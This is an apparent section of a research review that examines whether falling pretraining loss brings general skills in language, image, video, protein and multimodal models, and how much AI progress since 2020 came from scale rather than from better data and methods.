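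Arora and Goyal assume that each passage of text requires a random handful of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the passage. They define competence at a skill as the share of questions a model gets right in passages that need that skill. Since the skills are mixed at random, a model that makes few mistakes overall can't be bad at a large share of them. The same holds for combinations of skills, and they prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

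With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for a training corpus to contain. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these combinations must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. If the theory describes real models, this answers Marcus, but only in part, because the test passages still come from the same distribution as the training text.

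The proof assumes that a model's loss on the multiple-choice questions closely follows its excess loss on ordinary text, which is very close to what supporters of the scaling hypothesis need to show. Arora and Goyal do prove that suitable questions exist. If the excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-choice question there that the model gets wrong with a probability of at most √(2ε). But the model only has to pick which of two lists contains the next word, which hardly tests understanding, and an excess of only 0.02 nats still allows an error rate of 20%. Some of the excess may also come from details such as the habits of particular bloggers, which Millidge pointed out are part of the loss.

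### Wrong answers become more likely too

Many of the benchmarks used to test real models are multiple-choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined why scores on them are hard to predict. They analyzed the results of five model families on twelve such benchmarks, question by question.

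To score a model on a multiple-choice question, researchers look at the probability it gives each listed answer, out of everything it could have written. They count the question as correct if the right answer has a higher probability than any of the wrong ones.

A lower loss on the right answer doesn't always make a model more accurate, because wrong answers can become more probable too. Larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like, and the wrong answers are also plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that as a model grows, the probability it gives the right answer rises from 1% to 3% to 9%, while the probability of the most tempting wrong answer rises from 0.5% to 4% to 7%. The loss on the right answer falls steadily, but the model's top choice is right, then wrong, then right again.

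On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues also took the wrong answers into account, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of how good the probabilities are, didn't restore it. This is an important limit to the 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that continuous metrics make emergent abilities predictable, and all three helped find it.

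Marín (2025) reports a more extreme case in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*. In January 2024, he tested two families of openly available models, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion. He used 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the loss on the right answers fell by 31%, from 3.1 to 2.1. On arithmetic, the loss fell by a similar 27%, but accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

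Marín interprets this as the models learning to give wrong answers confidently. The whole improvement may instead come from the models starting to learn the format of the exam. If the answers are single letters and the loss is in nats, a loss of 2.1 means that the right letter has a probability of about 12%. A model with no knowledge of the subject that split its probability evenly among A, B, C and D would give the right letter 25%, for a loss of 1.39.

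The result is also less reliable than it looks. In a second experiment in the same paper, the unmodified OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 50% on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the constant 20% in the main experiment. The MMLU scores in the second experiment are all multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used as few as 16 questions. Later language models answer most MMLU questions correctly, so the ceiling doesn't apply to next-token prediction in general. Marín limits his conclusions to the models he tested. Still, his main experiment is a useful warning that the loss on a task can fall by almost a third without any improvement in the score.

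### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such failures are. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had found clear trends when they averaged over many benchmarks, and checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss.

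Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then suddenly improved.

The 39% is the share of tasks on which someone could have extrapolated the score from smaller models. A lower loss can also help on other tasks. A task with a sudden improvement, for example, counts as irregular here even though the models gained the skill.

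Some of the irregularity also comes from the details of the tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from another project that trained its own models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell erratically in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean trend in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was easier to see over a wider range of losses, and the second study's models covered too narrow a range to show it.

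A more serious problem is that the results depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, the two kinds of model did equally well on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss, since a model can be bad at predicting code and still understand stories. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at the same loss with one measure and the C4 models did better with the other.

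### One corpus, one curve

Loss is a much more consistent guide to skill when all the models train on the same text. Du and colleagues found that models trained on one corpus did equally well on various tasks if they had the same pretraining loss, whatever their size and however much of the corpus they had trained on. The mathematics models of 2020 had shown much the same pattern on problems harder than those in their training.

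In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of training affect the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. Across over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, the two losses followed a regular curve. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, while changing the tokenizer, model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. Even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely moved it.

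The table shows three of their models, all with the same architecture and 417 million parameters. The second column is an average over five collections of general text. The third is an average over five benchmarks, three of which also have their own columns.

| Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on right answers | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
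| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile (part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models predict general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model has a far lower loss on the exam questions in MMLU. This makes sense because FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value. The C4 model does slightly better on story endings and on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The model trained on part of the Pile predicts general text best of the three but does worst on both of those tests. Ranking these models by their loss on general text therefore doesn't reliably show how they rank on a particular skill.

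Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, not how many questions the models answered correctly. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the answers followed the curve closely. So two losses can have a very regular relationship before a model has any skill at the task.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the losses and benchmark scores of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu. In the main experiment they did nearly 4,000 runs, choosing the learning rate, batch size and other settings at random, and in another they also randomised the architecture. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, models with the same loss had similar scores, however they had reached it. But the curve that relates loss to score "varies wildly across tasks", and on some tasks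 a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. In their account, the data determine the curve, the loss determines how far along it a model is, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to lower the loss further.

This is the clearest description of the relationship so far, though the evidence for it comes from very small models. Models of this size probably guess on the harder benchmarks, and models that are all guessing will get similar scores whatever their losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges that the check needs tasks on which small models show some ability, such as the easier version of the ARC science questions. It also found that badly chosen training settings can hide even the scaling law for loss. The law wasn't visible when the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, and it became accurate only when they tried 256.

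Even with a fixed corpus, pretraining loss doesn't fully determine how well a model performs on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had also varied weight decay and seen no effect, but they tried only two values, 0.033 and 0.1.

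Changing the data doesn't always break the link between loss and skill. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding the training data and found that models from all of them fell on a single curve. But the curve shows an average over five benchmarks, which can hide differences between tasks. For harder tests, on which small models score close to zero, the paper used the loss on the right answer instead of the score.

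These studies mostly agree that loss is a good guide to which of two models is more skilled when both are trained on the same mixture of data, but a poor guide when the mixtures differ. Even within one mixture, the relationship between loss and skill has a different shape for each task and can include sudden jumps. The results partly support the case for scaling, since lowering the loss on a broad corpus usually improves a model's skills. But they also fit Millidge's view that a model learns its dataset, and most of these benchmarks test things that people have written about at length. The benchmarks provide little evidence about skills that text rarely shows, where believers in the weak hypothesis expect scale to fail.

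### Comparing losses across modalities

If models trained on two collections of web pages can have such different skills at the same loss, there is no reason to expect losses on photographs, video and text to be comparable. Lourie, Hu and Cho call pretraining losses on different data incomparable because each is an average over a different distribution. They were writing about text, where researchers can test both models on a third collection, but there is no obvious third collection for comparing a model trained on photographs with one trained on algebra.

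Subtracting the irreducible loss doesn't make improvements comparable across modalities. A reduction of a tenth of a nat might come from working out who a pronoun refers to in text, but from better guesses about the texture of grass in photographs.

The exponents also don't show which skills models gain or how quickly. In the October study, the reducible loss fell faster with compute for video than for 32×32 images, but that doesn't mean the video models gained skills faster, or that they gained the same skills.

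The language results suggest that, within each modality, a larger model with a lower loss on the same data will usually be better at the skills that can be learned from that data. Researchers have to identify those skills by testing models in each modality directly, as they have done with image and protein models.

A single network trained on a fixed mixture of text, images and sound might be an exception. Its loss over the whole mixture could be a guide to its skills, much as it is for a language model with a fixed corpus. But the October study used separate networks for different kinds of data, except for those that learned from captioned pictures. Changing the proportions of the mixture might also produce a new curve.

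## Have image, video and other models gained general skills with scale?

If the shared scaling laws indicated growing general ability, larger models of images, video or proteins should also gain a wider range of skills as their loss falls. The results vary a lot by type of data. The largest protein models are worse than medium-sized ones at one of the main tasks biologists want them for.

### Image generators

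Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid*, asked separately whether larger image models have a lower loss on new pictures and whether they do better by any other measure. They expected a power law for the loss but not necessarily for the other measures.

The researchers trained models that draw a picture from a written description, in four variants that combine two design choices. The first is how to turn a picture into tokens. A discrete tokenizer replaces each patch of the picture with one of 8,192 codes, while a continuous one describes each patch with 16 numbers and keeps more of the detail. The second is the order in which the model predicts patches. In raster order, it works row by row, as in the October study. In random order, it can fill in patches anywhere, using everything drawn so far.

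In all four variants, the loss fell as a power law with model size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. The pictures improved less regularly. Fan and colleagues scored them with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and GenEval. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, while GenEval checks whether a picture shows the objects, numbers, colours and positions given in the prompt.

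The models with discrete tokens in raster order, the closest of the four variants to the 2020 design, stopped improving on both measures at about 1 billion parameters, although their loss kept falling. The models with continuous tokens in random order improved up to 3 billion parameters, so the researchers trained a larger one. The table shows this variant at five sizes, and its last three columns are parts of the GenEval score.

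| Parameters | FID (lower is better) | GenEval overall | Two objects | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 billion | 7.23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 billion | 6.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 billion | 6.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 3.1 billion | 6.41 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10.5 billion | 6.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The largest image model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. It makes more realistic pictures and is much better at showing two requested objects together. But it gets their positions right only about four times in ten, no better than a model with 0.67 billion parameters, and the overall GenEval score stopped rising at 3.1 billion parameters. One possible reason is that image models of every size use the same separate language model to turn the prompt into numbers.

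Up to 3.1 billion parameters, the loss of this variant had a correlation of 0.92 with FID and −0.93 with GenEval. So the loss was a good guide to picture quality among models with the same design and data, much as it is for language models trained on one corpus, but a poor guide across designs. Changing the tokenizer hardly affected the relationship between losses in language, but it mattered a great deal for images because a discrete tokenizer throws away part of the picture. Even at 3 billion parameters, the models with discrete tokens couldn't draw an accurate Mona Lisa, because the tokens can't reproduce the painting properly and a model could predict them perfectly and still draw it badly.

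Image-recognition networks have also shown diminishing returns. In the 2020 experiment, larger networks kept making better ImageNet classifiers, but the largest had only 400 million parameters. Fan and colleagues cite later work in which enlarging a vision Transformer from 3 billion to 22 billion parameters improved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.25% when a simple classifier used its features. The gain was probably small partly because the smaller model was already very accurate, which left little room for improvement.

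None of these tests is very general. Drawing two dogs on request is useful, but under the strong hypothesis, a large enough model should also be able to do things that have little to do with drawing. Video models are a better place to look for such general skills, because predicting what happens next in a scene may require some knowledge of how the world works.

### Why video models lagged behind

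Sergey Levine, who studies robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley, offers an explanation in his June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* for why language models learned to solve difficult problems while video models learned to make convincing footage but did little that looked like reasoning. Many researchers had expected video to be the better route to intelligence, because predicting the next frame is much the same task as predicting the next word, and video contains far more information about the physical world.

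Levine uses this contrast to argue against the idea that the brain may learn by next-token prediction. The idea is tempting because we usually trust a scientific theory more if it is simple and explains a lot, as Hooke's law does for springs, and next-token prediction is a simple algorithm that produces systems that do many of the things people do. But if the brain learned this way, he argues, the algorithm should have worked just as well on video.

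Levine's explanation is that text is a record of human thought. A model that learns to predict text can copy the results of people's reasoning without learning to reason from experience as they did. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects and take them for the world. Levine compares internet text to those shadows because a model can learn from it only what people have thought and written about the world.

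If Levine is right, the common scaling curve is misleading, because only text contains human reasoning. The same method gives the same kind of curve on text and video, but a lower loss on video wouldn't bring the same skills. This resembles Millidge's point that a model learns its dataset. The difference matters less if the goal is only AI that can do intellectual work, since copying human reasoning well enough might achieve that.

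A year earlier, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) had suggested a more optimistic explanation in *Position*. They argued that video contains information about the physical world that is hard to express in words, but that people had used video generation mostly for entertainment. On this view, some skills may seem missing only because nobody had looked for them.

### Mazes and mirror images

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for general skills in Veo 3, the company's 2025 video generator. Without training the model further, they gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and checked whether the eight-second video it produced contained the solution to a task. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones.

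Veo 3 could do a wide range of tasks, including outlining the edges in a photograph, separating objects from each other, showing what floats and what sinks, rolling a burrito and completing a symmetrical pattern. Its predecessor, Veo 2, did much worse on the measured tasks. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture on a white background, Veo 2 produced the right number about as often as chance would, while Veo 3 did so in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 2 found a legal path within ten attempts for 14% of the mazes, and Veo 3 for 78%.

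Allowing ten attempts makes a big difference. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solves 78% of them within ten attempts would succeed on only about 14% of single attempts, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. If some mazes are harder than others, the single-attempt rate must be higher than 14%. The criterion for the 62 informal tasks was also lenient. The researchers made twelve videos for each task, judged them themselves, and took any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability.

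In visual analogy tests, a model sees one object before and after a change and must apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 managed this when the change was in colour or size, but when the object was rotated or reflected, both Veo 3 and Veo 2 scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Veo 3 also failed to give visual instructions for folding laundry or to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

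Some of Veo's apparent skill may come from a language model that rewrites the prompt before Veo generates anything. Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved some of the tasks, such as Sudoku. To check the main reasoning tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and found that it couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry problems or a robot navigation task. So Veo itself seems to contribute to solving those.

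Wiedemer and colleagues argue that a "GPT-3 moment for vision" is conceivable. GPT-3 was also worse than specialised systems at many tasks, and they point out that their scores are lower bounds, since the wording of the prompt changed the success rate on random symmetry patterns by up to 64 percentage points. The comparison with GPT-3 seems fair for the breadth of skills, but the GPT-3 researchers had trained models of eight sizes, so they could measure the effect of size. Veo 2 and Veo 3 are successive products released within about half a year of each other. Comparing them shows that video models have gained broad skills, but doesn't separate the effect of size from that of changes in data or training method.

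These results seem to weaken Levine's claim that video models don't reason, but his explanation may still hold. Mazes, Sudokus and symmetry puzzles are things people draw for each other, so footage of them also records human thought. There is also a small sign that Veo 3 follows its training data closely. It separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and the researchers suspect this is because so many videos use green screens.

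### Proteins

Proteins are a good test of Levine's idea because evolution, rather than people, produced their sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a network can treat it as a text in a 20-letter alphabet. Biologists have collected billions of these sequences.

Larger protein models predict these sequences better. *ProGen2* (2022) reported substantially lower perplexity for larger models, but cautioned that this reflects how well a model captures its training data, not necessarily how well a molecule works. Biologists measure how well proteins work with deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and tests each version. A model can predict the results without being trained on any such measurements. It predicts that a mutation is harmful if it gives the new amino acid a much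 lower probability than the original, and harmless if the two probabilities are nearly the same.

In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) list three families of protein models that get better at predicting fitness as they get larger, then stop improving and get worse.

| Family | Sizes that predict better | Larger sizes that predict worse |
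|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million | 3 billion, 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

Other work has also found that larger protein models do not always perform better. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* compared ESM models on 94 human proteins and found that performance peaked at 650 million parameters. The blog post *protein lms* (2026) summarises an analysis by the researcher Pascal Notin, in which performance in several model families levels off after 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. The post adds that very simple methods beat billion-parameter models when the simple methods combine a protein's three-dimensional structure with a comparison of related proteins.

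Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 99%. The other 19 share the remaining 1%, so each is on average almost 2,000 times less probable than the original, and every mutation there looks disastrous. If the model is that confident at nearly every position, it can't distinguish positions where a change would ruin the protein from those where it would hardly matter. A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability can't distinguish these positions either, because every mutation looks harmless.

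Hou and colleagues show both problems in PTEN, a human protein in which about 20% of mutations are harmful. The ESM2 model with 8 million parameters gave nearly all mutations a score close to zero, while the one with 15 billion gave most a strongly negative score. A model with 150 million parameters reproduced the split between harmful and harmless mutations. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

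Across 154 experiments, Hou and colleagues found that ESM2 models predict best when they give the original amino acids a probability of around 30%. Models near that level did about equally well whatever their size, so size seems to matter here mainly because it raises that probability. Size also made little difference at a given loss in the mathematics models of 2020, but a lower loss was always better for those models, whereas it helps ESM2 only up to a point.

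Biologists disagree about the cause of this decline. According to Hou and colleagues, Weinstein and colleagues attributed it to larger models estimating the distribution of natural proteins better. If that is right, the training objective conflicts with the task, because the proteins found in nature aren't a perfect guide to which proteins work. Hou and colleagues reply that the probabilities of large models often don't match the patterns among related proteins. The 15-billion-parameter model's average correlation with the measurements was 0.47 in the 69 experiments where its probabilities followed those patterns closely, and 0.23 in the 34 where they didn't. Hou and colleagues recommend adding such patterns to the training objective, which might well work but would change the method rather than the scale.

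Larger models do better, however, on viral proteins, which are rare in the training data. Hou and colleagues explain that even the largest models aren't yet confident enough about these proteins to pass the peak. Scale has also helped models predict protein structure. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, which introduced ProGen3, presents its 46-billion-parameter model as a success for scaling. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, since designing new proteins and scoring mutations are different skills.

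More data hasn't clearly helped models predict the effects of mutations either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on snapshots of a public database from 2011 to 2024 and found no clear hallmarks of a scaling law in these predictions. It concludes that the field hasn't yet reached data saturation, but the result would look the same if more sequences of this kind didn't help. For antibodies, *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found that larger models were no better at predicting aggregation or binding, and only marginally better at predicting stability under heat.

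In each family of protein models, the largest model had the lowest loss but was not the best at predicting mutations.

### One network for words and pictures

A single network trained on several kinds of data might use what it learns from one kind to perform better on the others. This would be much closer to general ability than having separate specialized models.

In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta studied how models scale when trained on mixtures drawn from seven modalities, including text, code, images and speech. They added a term to the usual scaling law for the interaction between two modalities. A joint model predicts the two worse than separate models would if they compete for the network's capacity, and better if learning one helps with the other. As a test, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it did better than the corresponding separate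 models.

More recently, Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, with LeCun among the senior researchers, examined whether vision and language scale alike. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), they trained networks from scratch on text, video, captioned pictures and recordings of robots moving around. The networks learned text by predicting the next token, and pictures by diffusion, in which a network learns to turn noise into an image. To find the best balance of model size and data, the researchers trained models of various sizes at each compute budget and looked for the lowest loss.

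The two modalities needed different balances of model size and data. The table shows how fast the best amount of each grows with compute, and how much each would grow if compute increased a thousandfold. It includes a second design, called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many small parts.

| Design and modality | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Model, with 1,000 times the compute | Data, with 1,000 times the compute |
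|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, language | 0.47 | 0.53 | 26 times larger | 39 times more |
| Ordinary, vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 13 times larger | 78 times more |
| Mixture of experts, language | 0.41 | 0.59 | 17 times larger | 59 times more |
| Mixture of experts, vision | 0.36 | 0.64 | 12 times larger | 83 times more |

As in 2020, the loss falls with compute as a power law plus a constant, but this time the exponents for model size don't match. The comparison with 2020 is imperfect because diffusion has a different loss and because a separate network, already trained on captioned pictures, prepared the images. Still, the mismatch is evidence against a universal rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

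Tong and colleagues calculate that if an ordinary network grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the best amount of vision data grows 14 times as much as the best amount of text, and that the factor reaches 51 at a trillion parameters, so no single training run can suit both modalities. The mixture of experts halves the gap between the exponents, partly because it can give the two modalities different amounts of capacity. In the trained network, most experts specialised in text.

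### Does knowledge cross over?

Some skills transfer between kinds of data, mostly from text to pictures. When Tong and colleagues added text to a fixed amount of visual data, the models generated better pictures. Adding visual data had little effect on the models' text predictions. The researchers suggest that text helps because people ask for pictures in words, so a model that understands the request better draws a better picture.

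*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found signs that training on text helps models with images beyond improving their understanding of requests. It kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. As text was added, the models got steadily better at answering questions about images, especially questions that required knowledge or reading text and charts. The loss on images fell even when the models generated them without a prompt, which a better understanding of requests can't explain. However, the models with more text also had up to five times as much training in total, which may explain some of the gain.

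In the other direction, from images to text, *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared models trained with images to matched models trained without them. The scaling law for text was nearly the same, and so were the average scores on 15 language benchmarks, though the models trained with images did somewhat better at coding and common sense. Levine would expect roughly this imbalance, since text contains people's conclusions about what they have seen, but a picture of a kitchen doesn't contain anyone's conclusions about algebra. Transfer between images and text might become more equal at a larger scale.

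The best evidence for general skill in these experiments comes from navigation. Tong and colleagues had a model predict what a robot would see next, given four frames from its camera and a movement written as text. To plan a route, a program tried many sequences of movements in the model and looked for those whose predicted view was closest to the goal. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video gave better results than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, models did about as well with 1% navigation data as with much more.

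The model could therefore learn most of what it needed for navigation from data that had nothing to do with robots, as the strong hypothesis predicts. This result fits Amodei's emphasis on broad data particularly well. Question answering showed a similar effect. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. But these experiments varied the breadth of the data, not the size of the model, and tested one skill at a time.

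In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim about crossover. They proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They tested whether vision models treat two pictures as similar when language models treat the captions as similar, and found more agreement for more capable models. If the hypothesis is right, it might not matter much in the long run whether a model learns from text or video. But the agreement they measured was still far from complete, and similar representations don't imply similar skills. A vision model and a language model could both represent cats as closer to dogs than to trucks, but only the language model could write an essay about them.

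### Too little compute, or the wrong data?

A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that these models were trained with much less compute than the leading language models. This is clearly true of the joint models. The scaling experiments of Tong and colleagues used up to about 10²¹ operations, and GPT-3 took about 300 times as many. A language model trained with so little compute wouldn't have been impressive either. Tong and colleagues' finding that vision needs much more data also supports this reply, because it suggests that vision models will reach a given level later, but it makes the hypothesis more expensive to act on.

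The reply is weaker for images. Fan and colleagues' 3.1-billion-parameter model took about 10²² operations to train, roughly as many as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. By a rough count, their largest model took a fifth as many as the full GPT-3, and its GenEval score had already stopped rising.

A lack of scale doesn't explain the protein results well. The largest xTrimoPGLM model has 100 billion parameters, and ProGen3 trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids, about five times as many tokens as GPT-3. Yet the smaller models in the same families, trained with less compute, predicted the effects of mutations better. The problem may be the data, since many sequences are near copies of each other, or the test, since scoring mutations by their probability may be a bad way to find out what a large model has learned. But if the data or the test has to change, scale alone isn't enough.

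Experiments on video models could most directly settle the disagreement. They would need to train a series of models that differ only in size, up to the compute of a leading language model, and test them on tasks chosen in advance, with no language model rewriting the prompts. If success at mazes, rotations and moving sofas rose together as the loss fell, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If the loss kept falling and the models still couldn't rotate an object, that would count against the hypothesis.

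A second experiment could test Levine's explanation by training models of the same size, with the same compute, on either footage of people repairing things, building things and solving problems or footage of nature. If only the models trained on footage of people learned to solve problems, the skill would have come from the human thought in that footage, and a thousand times as much footage of nature might add very little.

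## How much of the progress since 2020 came from scale alone?

For language models, the evidence on how much progress came from scale alone is indirect, because companies have used far more compute since 2020 but have also changed the data, the training methods and the way people use the models. A direct test would be to train a model with GPT-3's design and the same kind of web text, using the compute that companies use in 2026. Companies have little reason to do this because it would be very expensive and produce an outdated model.

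The answer also depends on what counts as scale. In the narrow sense, scale means more pretraining compute (the compute a model uses while it learns to predict text) with the rest of the method unchanged. The 2020 curves describe this kind of scale. In the broad sense, scale means more compute of any kind, including the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute a finished "reasoning model" uses to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Amodei's list of ingredients fits the broad sense.

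### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to a test of the narrow reading. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how much that should have improved benchmark scores, based on the trend across eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released these models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so they probably differ mainly in scale. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted for its extra compute, or better.

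So pretraining still worked, but it had become an expensive way to improve a model. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was better at many useful tasks, including coding, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it took less compute to train. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, the training that follows. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same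 performance. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

GPT-5 was typical in this respect. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would make them about 56 times larger over that period. But large models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

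If scale means only the compute used to train a model once, then a better model came from less scale. The claim that progress came from scale is easier to defend if scale includes all the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

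The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) allow a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from scale. The paper places 179 models on one capability scale by giving each model a capability C and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model is predicted to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It uses no information about compute.

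GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. If the whole gain of 0.49 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 came from extra pretraining compute, scale in the narrow sense explains less than half of the 1.05 gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its real share is probably smaller, since OpenAI had two years to improve its data and methods before GPT-4.5. But this calculation assumes that the contributions are additive, which is doubtful.

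### The same ability for less compute

Another way to measure the contribution of everything besides scale is by how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI estimated that the required compute halved every eight months, Amodei guessed that it fell by a factor of about four a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated a factor of about three a year from openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

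MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher figure. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, fitted a line through the models from 2023–2025 that used training compute most efficiently.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 times | 9 times |
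| Amodei | about 4 times | 16 times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 256 to 3,600 times |

Part of the gap comes from what MIRI counts. Its figure includes post-training, and a count of training compute misses the work that reasoning models shift from training to use. Companies may also tune newer models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also find faster progress than earlier work did, though they consider their results broadly consistent with it.

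*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an estimate can also change about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or a difficult target score. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, which makes newer designs look less impressive.

Even on a low estimate, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold every year, the improvement from 2020 to 2026 would be equivalent to about 700 times as much compute. That is a long extrapolation, but it makes it hard to treat methods and data as minor factors compared with scale.

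Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this gain may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it. The small models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had very different losses on exam answers, which shows how this could work. Selecting educational pages narrows the data towards skills that somebody has chosen, whereas Branwen's strong hypothesis requires varied data. Improving a model this way is closer to Millidge's view that a model learns its dataset.

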